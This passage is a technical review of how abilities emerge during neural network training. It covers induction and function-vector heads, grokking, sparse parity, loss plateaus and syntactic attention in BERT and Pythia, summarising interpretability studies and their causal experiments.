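The in-context learning score measures how much a longer passage helps prediction. Many researchers instead use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its input. For instance, a model given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" should continue with "Cairo". Copying can't produce this answer, because "Cairo" doesn't appear in the input.

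*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified heads whose combined output represents a task, such as naming a country's capital. Adding this output, called a function vector, to a model's internal activity can make the model perform the task without any examples. Some of these heads were induction heads, but others did not respond to repeated random tokens the way induction heads do.

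Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy. But in models above a billion parameters, removing only the induction heads that did not also score highly as function-vector heads did about as much damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still did serious damage when the strongest induction heads were kept. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads had more effect than removing function-vector heads on the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, though this advantage shrank as models grew. Much of the apparent conflict with the 2022 results therefore comes from using "in-context learning" to mean both few-shot accuracy and lower loss on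 later tokens.

In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared suddenly around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end of training. Many of them had been induction heads earlier, so Yin and Steinhardt suggested that induction might help models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. Few-shot accuracy also began to rise about when induction heads formed. Yin and Steinhardt could not tell from saved checkpoints whether one change had made the other possible.

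Şahin and colleagues tested this by training a model with a billion parameters and leaving out of the loss every token that completed a pair seen earlier in the passage. Training therefore rewarded copying much less. The model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66 percent lower than with normal training. After 5,000 steps, its accuracy was 13.3 percent, compared with 93.7 percent for a normal model. Leaving out the same number of randomly chosen tokens gave 93.5 percent, so the drop depended on which tokens were left out.

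The altered model no longer showed the sudden improvement in the loss gap between the 50th and 500th tokens, but it could still learn from a few examples. On 34 tasks that require new answers, it averaged 19.5 percent and the normal model 20.6 percent. When the researchers excluded the correct answer from the examples, the altered model scored higher, at 22.1 percent against 15.1. Both models began to learn these tasks at about the same point in training. The normal model showed no sudden improvement on tokens that copying could not predict. A comparison at 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results.

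This is strong evidence that few-shot learning does not need the sudden drop, although the main results come from one seed per condition. Induction heads may still play a role, since the altered model had some weak ones. Other kinds of copying may also help. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) identified induction heads that copy whole words or concepts instead of single tokens, and showed that these heads are responsible for tasks such as translating words. When the researchers disabled the heads that copy single tokens, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly.

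In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) did the opposite and added copying exercises to the training text of models with up to a billion parameters. Induction heads became more active, but few-shot performance did not consistently improve. Removing the strongest induction heads still hurt few-shot learning more than removing random heads, especially in models trained only on natural text. This does not contradict Yin and Steinhardt, who found that removing induction heads had little effect only when they kept the ones that were also part of the function-vector mechanism.

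In small attention-only models, researchers have shown that induction heads produce most of the in-context learning that appears during the drop, and work on minimal models explains why it can appear so suddenly. Şahin and colleagues provide causal evidence that copying also drives the sudden change in models with a few billion parameters. Baherwani and colleagues found that Pythia models needed both a previous-token head and a copying head when they suddenly learned to continue a repeated string. But the broader claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models still rests on correlation, and the later evidence counts against it if in-context learning means few-shot learning.

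## Gradual internal change before a sudden drop, 2022 to 2025

The experiments on induction heads tied a drop in the loss to a structure that formed at about the same time. In some simpler tasks, researchers have found internal changes that begin well before the drop, while the loss is still flat, and they track these changes with progress measures. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, define a progress measure loosely, as any function of the state of training that helps to predict how much longer the network will need. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, also require the measure to move before the sudden change, vary more smoothly and have a causal link to it.

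### Sparse parity

Barak and colleagues trained networks on a task called sparse parity. The input is a string of n random bits, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of k particular bits. The network must learn from examples which bits matter. For example, if there are five bits and the first two matter, the answer to (−1, +1, +1, −1, −1) is −1, and the answer to (−1, −1, +1, −1, +1) is +1. Baherwani and colleagues later used the same parity rule for each output bit in their toy task.

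The loss stays flat because a partly correct guess is no more accurate than a completely wrong one. If the first and second bits are the ones that matter, a guess of the first and third is right only when the second and third bits are equal, which is half the time. A guess that includes neither relevant bit is also right half the time. With 50 bits, of which three matter, there are 19,600 possible sets of three, and all but one of them score exactly at chance. A learner that can only check the accuracy of one set after another cannot tell when it is close.

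Neural networks solved the task anyway. Barak and colleagues tried 15 network configurations on strings of 10 to 30 bits, of which two to four were relevant. With a suitable learning rate, every configuration reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. Most of the training curves stayed at chance level for a long time and then dropped rapidly. An exception was wide networks whose units raise their input to the power k, which improved steadily from the start.

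The networks do not seem to have been searching at random until they got lucky. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any other, so a few runs out of many should finish almost at once, but none did in a million runs. Runs that shared the same starting weights also finished at similar times, even though they saw different examples. Making a network much wider did not shorten training in proportion, as making more guesses at once would shorten a random search.

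### The signal in the gradient

The gradient contains information about the relevant bits from the first step. Barak and colleagues explain this with a single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1, and a loss equal to −(answer × output). The average gradient for the weight on bit xᵢ is

gradientᵢ = −average of (answer × xᵢ × active)

where "active" is 1 if the bits add up to zero or more, and 0 otherwise. In the five-bit example, the answer is x₁x₂. For the relevant bit x₁, the product of the answer and the bit is just x₂, because x₁ times itself is always 1. For the irrelevant bit x₃, it is x₁x₂x₃. When the bits add up to a positive number, any single bit is more likely to be +1 than −1, whereas a product of three bits is only weakly related to the sum. Averaged over all 32 strings, the gradient is −0.1875 for each relevant bit and +0.0625 for each irrelevant one. Gradient descent therefore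 raises the two relevant weights and slightly lowers the other three, even though a single unit of this kind can't compute the answer.

When the input has n bits, k of them relevant, with n odd and k even, the gradient on a relevant bit is (n − k)/(k − 1) times as large as the gradient on an irrelevant one. With 51 bits and four relevant ones, this ratio is about 16, but the gradients are only about 0.0011 and 0.00007. Random variation between examples hides such a small signal until the network has trained on several hundred thousand of them. Training doesn't depend on luck, but it has to accumulate the signal over many steps.

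Barak and colleagues solved the whole course of training for an idealised network. It divides the bits into k groups with one relevant bit each, forms a weighted sum of each group and multiplies the sums together. If all weights start at 1 and the gradient is exact, the weights on irrelevant bits never change, while the weight w on each relevant bit follows

rate of change of w = w^(k−1)

For k = 3, the solution is w = 1/(1 − t). If each group also contains 100 irrelevant bits, the network's error is roughly as follows:

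| Time | Relevant weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 49.8% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 47% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 34% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 7% |
| 0.97 | 33 | 0.1% |

The 100 irrelevant bits in a group typically add up to about 10 in one direction or the other, so they outweigh the relevant bit until its weight is of similar size. The error stays above 49 percent for about 70 percent of the total time, during which the relevant weight more than triples. The weight therefore starts growing long before the error visibly drops, but its growth speeds up. It takes half of the total time to go from 1 to 2 and only a twentieth to go from 10 to 20.

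In ordinary networks, Barak and colleagues saw the weights on the relevant bits diverge from the rest during the plateau. The loss visibly improved only once these weights were larger than all the others. Their proof for ordinary two-layer networks requires large batches and specially chosen starting weights, but in their experiments batches of one example were enough. Sparse parity has since become a common test case, including in models of how loss falls with network size.

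### Grokking

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI described a different kind of delay. They trained small transformers on part of a table of calculations and tested them on the rest. One such calculation was addition modulo 97, which keeps only the remainder after division by 97, so 60 + 50 = 13. The numbers were arbitrary symbols to the networks, which had to learn from the examples how the symbols were related.

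In their best-known example, the network trained on half of a table for division modulo 97. Its accuracy on that half was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. The test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall. In grokking, the sudden fall is in the test loss and comes long after the training loss is low, so a plot of the training loss alone would not show it.

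The rise in test accuracy in this example happened somewhere in the last 900,000 steps of a million-step run, so it may look abrupt mainly on a logarithmic axis. Power and colleagues also chose the settings to show how late the improvement could come. According to *Training Neural Networks to Grok* in Communications of the ACM, the team discovered the effect after accidentally leaving a model to train for much longer than usual. The name "grokking" comes from a 1961 novel by Robert Heinlein, in which to "grok" something is to understand it completely.

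The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. In a task that involved combining permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when the training set was 25 to 30 percent of the table, making it one percentage point smaller increased the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 percent. With larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose at closer to the same time. For some operations, the network never generalised, even when trained on 95 percent of the table.

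### How a network adds on a circle

Nanda and colleagues worked out what happens inside a network during the delay. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network fitted these pairs quickly but did not generalise to the rest until about epoch 10,000. An epoch is one pass through the training data. Each epoch was a single step here because every batch contained all the training pairs.

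The trained network treats the numbers like hours on a clock with 113 positions:

1. It converts each input number a into an angle, wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and represents this angle by its sine and cosine.
2. It adds the two angles with standard trigonometric identities, such as cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

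With a single value of k, which Nanda and colleagues call a frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. When the network adds the two scores, the correct answer gets 2 and the wrong one gets 0.008. The main network used five frequencies, and four networks with other seeds used three or four each.

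Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing frequencies from the output. In the main network, removing everything except the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70 percent, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful. In the four other networks, removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, compared with about 4.7 for giving every answer the same probability. The evidence for a specific computation is much more complete here than for the large models in the induction-head study, because the researchers could account for nearly all of the network's output.

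### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Nanda and colleagues turned these removal tests into two progress measures, which they computed throughout training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the output. It shows how well the trigonometric algorithm would do on its own. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed. It stays low if the network has memorised those pairs, and rises as the network comes to rely on the algorithm.

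| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | low | high | rises | begins to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | low | falls suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

The algorithm develops over about 8,000 epochs in which neither the training loss nor the test loss changes much. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the analysis to other operations, explains that noise from the memorised solution badly hampers the algorithm during this time. The memorised answers are correct for the training pairs but interfere with the output on new ones. The test loss falls only when the network removes them.

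The network sheds them because of weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Weight decay favours the algorithm, which can fit the training pairs with smaller weights than memorisation needs. In a typical run without weight decay, the excluded loss did not rise and the network did not generalise. Some runs with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did generalise without weight decay, so another form of regularisation can have the same effect.

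The phases appeared in the same order in all five runs. Memorisation always ended at around epoch 1,400, but the later phases began at different times. Some internal quantities changed sharply. The weights concentrated on a few frequencies mainly during cleanup, when their overall size also fell steeply, and the restricted loss curve bent at the start of that phase. The case for gradual learning therefore depends on when the circuit began to form.

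### Why the test loss lags behind

A network can learn the same algorithm without grokking. When Nanda and colleagues trained on 60 percent or more of the pairs, the test loss fell together with the training loss. They found versions of the trigonometric algorithm in every network that generalised after training with weight decay. The long gap between the two losses depends on the training set-up.

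They also studied five-digit addition with new problems at every step, so the network could not memorise them. The loss fell in several steps as the network learned the digits of the answer one at a time. One of these steps was not visible in the average loss because it overlapped with the end of another. When the researchers limited the training set to 700 problems, a gap opened between training and test loss. The same happened in a task that requires induction heads. Grokking in these cases seems to be an ordinary sudden drop that memorisation hides in the training loss and delays in the test loss.

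*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) explains the gap by comparing how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the weights. Plots of loss against weight size are typically L-shaped for training loss and U-shaped for test loss. A network with large weights can fit its training data and still be far from the bottom of the U, which it reaches only after its weights shrink. Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, where it doesn't normally appear, and to eliminate it on algorithmic tasks.

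However, neither weight decay nor gradient descent can fully explain grokking. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) reports grokking in Recursive Feature Machines, a method that repeatedly re-estimates which features of the input matter and does not use gradient descent. The training loss was zero at every iteration, so it could not be used to predict the sudden improvement. The study attributes this improvement entirely to the learning of suitable features. Some physicists treat grokking as a phase transition in the strict sense.

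In *Grokking as Structural Inference*, Hidajat, Stoll and An (2026) argue that the delay in transformers is the time needed to learn where to attend. They proved that the gradient on an attention score is at most proportional to the square root of the loss. If memorisation reduces the loss from 1 to 0.0001, this limit falls by a factor of 100, other things being equal. The attention pattern then barely improves until weight decay has eroded the memorised solution. They also added a term to the loss that pushes attention towards the relevant tokens. In theory this removes the delay, and in their experiments it could speed up grokking.

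This seems to conflict with the finding that a circuit forms throughout the plateau, but the theory concerns tasks in which most tokens are distractions. Nanda and colleagues' input was only two numbers and an equals sign, so their network had little to search through. Some grokking plateaus may therefore contain much less hidden progress than theirs did.

### The moving-window sum

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied plateaus without memorisation. In their main task, the moving-window sum, the network receives 16 numbers and must copy the first one, then give the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. For an input that begins 5, 14, 9, the output begins 5, 2, 6. They generated 256 new sequences for every step, so the training and test losses were practically the same. The loss plateaued and then fell suddenly.

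During the plateau, the network already had a partial solution that gave the first output correctly. It learned partial solutions to other tasks too. When adding numbers, it first learned the leading digit of the sum, which is only ever 0 or 1. When rearranging a list in a specified order, it first learned to produce the right items in the wrong order.

The remaining outputs were highly repetitive. About 50 steps into training, roughly 80 percent of outputs were the same as the next one, which had rarely happened at the start. The network's internal states, the lists of numbers that represent each position in the sequence, had also come to point in nearly the same direction. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in exactly the same direction, rose to about 0.95, excluding the first output position. Because the states were almost identical, the network could hardly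 give different answers at different positions.

The data alone did not cause the repetition. In a task where no two consecutive correct outputs were equal, the network still produced only a few distinct numbers early on, and the average similarity reached 0.8. When the correct output was just the first number repeated, the loss had no noticeable plateau. Gopalani and Hu suggest that transformers repeat early in training because repetitive sequences are easy for them to learn.

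Meanwhile, attention was improving. Each output of the moving-window sum depends on at most two input numbers, so the researchers knew where the network should attend. They defined

attention progress = attention on the correct positions / total attention

using absolute values, since attention could be negative in their network. The measure climbed from near 0 to near 0.8 over training. Between steps 50 and 150, while the loss was barely falling, attention progress rose noticeably, and both the repetition and the similarity declined.

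### Changing attention during training

To test whether slow learning of attention caused the plateau, Gopalani and Hu intervened during training. In some runs, they multiplied the attention on the correct positions by a constant. In others, they took parts of a fully trained network, held them fixed and trained the rest from a random start.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiply correct attention by 10 | shorter plateau, similarity peaks at about 0.6 |
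| Multiply correct attention by 0.5 or 0.2 | longer plateau, more repetition |
| Supply the final attention map | no significant plateau |
| Supply the final MLP | plateau remains |
| Supply the final embeddings | plateau remains |

Embeddings are the lists of numbers with which a network first represents each token. The final attention map depends on them, so the researchers had to supply both together, but the embeddings alone did not help. Supplying the finished MLP did not remove the plateau, so the attention map seems to be the bottleneck, and the effect does not seem to come simply from leaving the network less to learn. The scaling experiments support this, but they are weaker evidence because scaling also changes how strongly the relevant numbers affect the output.

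Gopalani and Hu used linear attention, which omits the exponential step in ordinary attention. This rules out one existing explanation for such plateaus, that the exponential step makes the gradient vanish. They saw the same repetition and similarity with ordinary attention, but the plateau was longer. They do not know why the network learns the correct attention map so slowly.

Attention may not always improve so visibly before the loss drops. In the 16-bit task of Baherwani and colleagues, attention narrowed sharply as the loss fell. Both studies identify attention as the bottleneck but differ on how gradually it changes, which may be partly due to the choice of measure. Baherwani and colleagues measured entropy, or how widely a head spreads its attention. Entropy can stay high while the correct positions slowly gain a small share of that attention.

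Repetition and near-parallel internal states also occur early in the training of large language models. Gopalani and Hu had four Pythia models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, generate eight tokens in response to each of 100 science questions. The average similarity between a model's internal states was 0.4 to 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many answers repeated a single token, such as a line break. In OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the similarity fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. These measurements do not cover attention progress, so they are not evidence that a hidden mechanism grows steadily before a drop in a large model's loss.

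### When does a network acquire the computation?

In each of these tasks, the network acquires a reusable computation, as the common interpretation of sudden drops says. The modular-addition network applies its algorithm to pairs it has never seen, and the parity network finds the right bits among many irrelevant ones. But the drop only marks when the computation starts to lower the loss, and the computation may have started to form much earlier. In the modular-addition network, the circuit started to form about 8,000 epochs before the test loss dropped.

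The reason the benefit is delayed differs between tasks. In the parity network, irrelevant bits mask the relevant ones, and in the modular-addition network, memorised answers interfere with the algorithm. Saad and Solla's student network had a similar hidden stage, in which differences between its units grew exponentially while the error stayed flat.

Still, the first trace of a concept seems too little to say that a network has it. In the idealised parity network, the relevant weights have doubled by time 0.5, but the network gives the right answer only 50.2 percent of the time. The modular-addition network offers a stronger case that the ability exists before the drop, because removing everything except the key frequencies reveals it. A network can therefore build a mechanism gradually and become able to use it quite suddenly. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends speaking of a phase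 transition only when some quantity tracks the internal mechanism, since a jump in accuracy alone doesn't show whether the network has just built the mechanism or just become able to use it.

### Choosing a measure after the solution is known

One objection is that researchers chose these measures after they knew the answer. Nanda and colleagues took the key frequencies from the trained network and then looked for them at earlier checkpoints. Since training started without those frequencies and ended with them, some measure of their strength was bound to rise in between. Barak and colleagues warn that trivial progress measures exist. A program that tries every possible set of bits in a fixed order will finish at a predictable time, so the number of sets tried counts as a progress measure, even though nothing about the solution has formed gradually.

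The objection has some merit, because the measures do not transfer easily. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that a measure of how few frequencies dominate the weights works well for modular addition, but multiplication needs a measure of whether the weights favour sines or cosines. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites evidence that different training settings can produce qualitatively different circuits for the same task. With enough candidate measures, a researcher could probably find one that rises smoothly before almost any drop.

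But a measure that had to change at some point did not have to change during the plateau. The restricted loss, for example, could have stayed high until the test loss fell. The measures can also stay flat, as the excluded loss did in training without weight decay. For sparse parity, there is a theoretical reason to expect early progress, because the gradient favours the relevant bits from the first step. Gopalani and Hu's interventions also changed the length of the plateau itself, which does not depend on the choice of measure.

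Some measures also require less knowledge of the solution. For parity, Barak and colleagues used the largest distance any weight had moved from its starting value. Random noise moves a weight in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, while a consistent gradient moves it in proportion to the number of steps, so the largest movement eventually reveals the signal even if no one knows which bits matter. For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues calculated the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 possible frequencies and took the highest value. The results were broadly similar to those for the known key frequencies, although the method still assumes that the solution consists of frequencies. Gopalani and Hu's similarity measure requires no knowledge of the task, but it tracks how far the network has moved from its early repetitive state, which may reveal little about the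 specific computation it is learning.

A harder test would be to predict a drop before it happens. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say when the sudden change will come, because they don't know what value of their measures would trigger it. Communications of the ACM describes a different approach by Irina Rish's team at the Université de Montréal, who trained transformers on arithmetic and found early oscillations in the training loss of runs that later grokked. Looking for these oscillations doesn't require knowing the solution and could help engineers abandon unpromising runs, but it predicts only whether a network will generalise, not when it will do so.

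## Syntax in BERT and a test by intervention during training, 2023

Researchers can write down exact solutions for modular addition and sparse parity, but not for ordinary language. However, linguists described English grammar long before language models existed, so researchers can check part of what a model learns against an independent standard. Chen and colleagues did this with BERT in 2023. They linked a sudden drop in its loss to attention heads that follow grammatical relations, and then changed the training objective to encourage or discourage those heads.

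### Measuring grammar inside and outside the network

BERT learns by masked language modelling. The training program hides 15 percent of the tokens in a passage, and BERT predicts them from the words on both sides. Chen and colleagues trained it on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, with three random seeds.

They compared its attention with dependency parses. A dependency parse links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, called its parent. In "birds build ugly nests", the parent of "ugly" is "nests", and the parent of "nests" is "build". Some heads in a trained BERT specialise in one kind of link. For example, one may connect adjectives with nouns while another connects verbs with their objects. Chen and colleagues call this pattern syntactic attention structure, and they measured it with an unlabelled attachment score:

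1. For each head, the guessed parent of a word is the other word that shares the largest attention weight with it, in either direction.
2. For each kind of grammatical link, they chose the head whose guesses were right most often.
3. The score is the share of all words for which the chosen head guesses the correct parent.

If the best head for adjectives is right 80% of the time and the best head for objects is right 30% of the time, their combined score is 0.55.

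The attachment score measures only where the heads attend. Chen and colleagues tested BERT's grasp of grammar with BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has an acceptable sentence and an unacceptable one, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". They hid the tokens of each sentence one at a time and added up the log probabilities that BERT gave to the hidden tokens. BERT gets a pair right if the acceptable sentence has the higher total, so guessing would score 0.5.

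### Two breaks within one drop

The loss fell steeply between about step 20,000 and step 30,000. The attachment score rose sharply as this drop began, then levelled off while the loss kept falling. BLiMP accuracy began to climb quickly only in the later part of the drop. Chen and colleagues dated the changes with their break-point formula and found this order in all three seeds. They also checked five runs from MultiBERTs, a public set of BERT models trained with different seeds. These runs were consistent with these results, but their checkpoints were too far apart to show which change came first.

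This single drop in the loss therefore reflected at least two changes. The first affected more than grammar. When Chen and colleagues briefly trained each checkpoint on other language tasks, performance on most of them jumped at about the same time as the attachment score. But accuracy on a few kinds of BLiMP sentence fell at that point.

Both breaks remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with continuous measures, which guards against a common objection to reports of sudden learning. For attention, they measured the weight on the correct word instead of checking whether that weight was the largest. For BLiMP, they divided the probability of the acceptable version by the combined probability of both versions.

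They also estimated how many dimensions BERT's internal representations effectively occupied. This number fell for most of training but rose between the two breaks, which they interpreted as a short phase of memorisation. The evidence for this is weaker, because different measures of complexity can give very different results for the same network.

### Rewarding and penalising syntactic attention

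Earlier evidence that these heads matter came from finished networks. Chen and colleagues cite one 2019 study that observed the heads in BERT and another that found that removing specialised heads did more damage than removing others. Neither could show whether a network needs such heads in order to learn grammar. To test this, they added a term to the loss:

loss = prediction loss + λ × (sum of γ over all grammatically linked pairs of words)

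An automatic parser supplied the grammatical links between words. For each linked pair, γ is the largest attention weight that any head gives from the first word to the second, plus the largest from the second to the first. A positive λ penalises this syntactic attention and a negative λ rewards it. Chen and colleagues used a λ of 0.001 to suppress it. For a passage with 400 linked pairs and a γ of 1 for each, the penalty would add 0.001 × 400 = 0.4 to the loss. Gradient descent can then reduce the total loss by moving attention away from grammatically linked words, even if the predictions get worse.

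The table gives the average results for three seeds per condition. The losses are prediction losses, without the added term.

| Syntactic attention | Loss, 100,000 steps | BLiMP, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | BLiMP, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
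| Suppressed for first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |

A loss of 1.77 means that BERT gives the hidden token a geometric mean probability of about 17 percent. The figure is 13 percent for the network in which syntactic attention was suppressed throughout training and 9 percent for the network in which it was promoted.

Under constant suppression, neither the jump in attachment score nor the later jump in BLiMP accuracy clearly appeared. The figures at 300,000 steps suggest that the penalty did more than slow all learning. The suppressed network's loss was then 1.76, almost the same as the normal network's at 100,000 steps, but it scored 0.62 on BLiMP, compared with the normal network's 0.74 at that earlier point. The promoted network had a much worse loss than the normal network but equally good grammar. Syntactic attention therefore seems to matter for grammar in particular.

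The suppressed network still did better than guessing, so it must have learned some grammar in another way. Chen and colleagues accept that networks eventually find other ways to represent some of these abilities. The BLiMP averages are also imprecise, with standard errors as large as 0.05.

Promoting syntactic attention improved the loss early in training but worsened it later. This may be partly because the reward for syntactic attention continued throughout training. A network that can lower its total loss by attending to grammatical neighbours will keep doing so even where other words would be more useful for prediction.

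### A competing strategy

The suppressed network's loss also dropped suddenly, at about step 6,000. This was well before the normal network's drop, and for a while the suppressed network had the lower loss. Chen and colleagues concluded that syntactic attention competes with another useful strategy, which the network learns sooner when the penalty suppresses syntactic attention.

To identify this strategy, the researchers hid one token in text fragments of different lengths. The suppressed network improved on long fragments first and then on progressively shorter ones. Its attention also favoured nearby words less than a normal network's did. The strategy therefore seems to rely more on the general content of a passage than on local grammar. The researchers warn that attention weights are an imperfect guide to which words a network uses.

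If the other strategy is useful, a network might benefit from learning some of it before syntactic attention takes over. Chen and colleagues therefore removed the penalty at various points in training. Removing it after 3,000 steps gave the best loss at step 100,000, 1.75 compared with 1.77 for normal training. The jump in attachment score also came earlier and was larger. But they chose 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest test loss at step 100,000, so the comparison at that step is biased in its favour. By step 300,000 the two losses were equal, and no significant advantage remained on the other tests.

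Saphra told Quanta Magazine that starting a network on easy material backfires at larger scales. The brief benefit of early suppression fits that view but only weakly supports it.

Removing the penalty at around step 6,000, in the middle of the suppressed network's own drop, did much more harm, and networks treated this way did worst on every measure. The pattern was the same when the researchers tested each network 50,000 steps after removing the penalty, so a shorter period of normal training was not the cause. After much longer suppression, the jump in attachment score never returned. Chen and colleagues concluded that a network can go through one of the two transitions but not both in succession, and that a disturbance during a transition can cause lasting damage. However, the results at 300,000 steps include only the network whose penalty was removed after 3,000 steps, so the harm may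 fade with time.

### How strong is the causal evidence?

Olsson and colleagues had already changed a network's design to make induction heads easier to form. The BERT experiment could encourage or suppress syntactic attention without changing the design. Suppressing it changed what the network learned, which supports a causal role for syntactic attention in a way that two changes occurring at the same point in training cannot.

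Across the 25 finished MultiBERTs models, however, the attachment score did not predict either loss or BLiMP accuracy, which seems to count against a causal role for syntactic attention. One possible explanation is that a network needs only a certain amount of it. If every ordinary run passes that threshold, the remaining differences between runs need not affect grammar. The runs that promoted syntactic attention suggest such a threshold, because their BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply before the attachment score had stopped rising. But the correlation could also be missing because syntactic attention is a by-product, so the causal claim depends on the intervention.

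Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, found a similar gap in a wider range of models. They trained probes to reconstruct dependency parses from the internal states of 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. The accuracy of the reconstructed parses did not significantly predict a model's overall BLiMP score, though it did predict performance on one of 13 types of grammatical phenomenon, agreement between words such as "patients" and "themselves". The researchers treated this exception with caution because a control probe that ignored syntax could also correlate strongly with a test of word forms. Their probes used internal states, not attention, but the result is another reason not to use a measure of syntactic structure as a substitute for a test of grammatical ability.

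The penalty may also affect more than grammar. In "birds build ugly nests", "build" helps to predict "nests" because of the words' meanings as well as their grammatical link. The penalty discourages strong attention between them whatever the reason for it. A useful control would be to penalise attention between words that are equally close together but have no grammatical link.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that better training settings might remove the suddenness. Their experiment is therefore better evidence that syntactic attention helps a network learn grammar than that a network must acquire it suddenly.

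*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) extended the experiment to models that predict the next token. In Pythia models, the attachment score jumped after about 512 million tokens of training, and BLiMP accuracy rose sharply straight afterwards. The order was less clear in small versions of GPT-2, an earlier model from OpenAI. Their BLiMP accuracy was already rising before the attachment score jumped, paused at about the time of the jump, and then rose again, so some grammatical ability came before syntactic attention.

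Aoyama and Wilcox then trained two-layer GPT-2 models with a similar penalty at two strengths. With the weaker penalty, the attachment score rose briefly and then fell almost to zero, and with the stronger one it hardly rose. After the point where the jump would normally occur, BLiMP accuracy was highest without a penalty and lowest with the stronger one. Because the effect grew with the penalty, chance is a less likely explanation, although a stronger penalty would probably also have stronger side effects.

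Aoyama and Wilcox were mainly interested in how well a model's predictions match the time people take to read each word. In most of their data, this match was best around the time the specialised heads formed, and it declined afterwards. Models trained with a penalty on syntactic attention generally ended with a better match, despite their poorer grammar. Some decline remained, and they suggest that their penalties may not have suppressed the whole transition.

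### Explaining a network by its training history

In *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient, Saphra criticises the habit of studying only the finished model. She argues that researchers should explain a network's parts by how they developed, as biologists explain the parts of an organism. A structure in the finished model may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a side effect that never had a function. It may also have depended on an earlier structure or competed with another one. The BERT experiments provide evidence that grammatical ability depends on syntactic attention, and that syntactic attention competes with the strategy that uses wider context.

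*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best support for this view. It studied how Pythia models choose the verb in pairs of phrases such as "the key to the cabinet is" and "the keys to the cabinet are". A model passed a pair only if it got both versions right. At step 512, every model passed fewer than 2 percent of the pairs, because the models always preferred singular verbs. By step 2,000 of 143,000, ten models with 410 million parameters and different seeds had a median accuracy of 96.9 percent, which fell to 91.7 percent by the end of training.

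The mechanism kept changing long after the models had learned the task. In a model with a billion parameters, two heads in the last layer at first carried nearly all the information about whether the subject was singular or plural. By step 18,000, a head two layers earlier had become the most important. No model had the same three leading heads at the end of training as at step 2,000. The number of neurons involved tended to fall during training, except in two runs where it rebounded at the same time as a loss spike.

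In the finished billion-parameter model, Yao and colleagues traced most of the signal to 18 neurons and one head. Replacing the activity of these parts with their activity for the opposite version of the phrase moved the model's preference between "is" and "are" 83 percent as far as changing the subject itself did. But other heads were mostly responsible for the ability when it first appeared, which studying only the finished model would not reveal. A model can therefore suddenly gain a lasting ability through a different mechanism from the one that later performs it.

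*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports a related change in how Pythia models use context to tell apart the meanings of ambiguous words. In the smallest model, two attention heads attended more and more to the clarifying word as this ability improved. By the end of training, removing one of them had nearly the same effect as removing both.

Saphra accepts that a finished model is enough to answer some questions, such as whether a neuron responds to a certain kind of word. She also says that establishing causes requires experiments, not just watching a network train. She advises repeating any analysis of a finished model on several earlier checkpoints.

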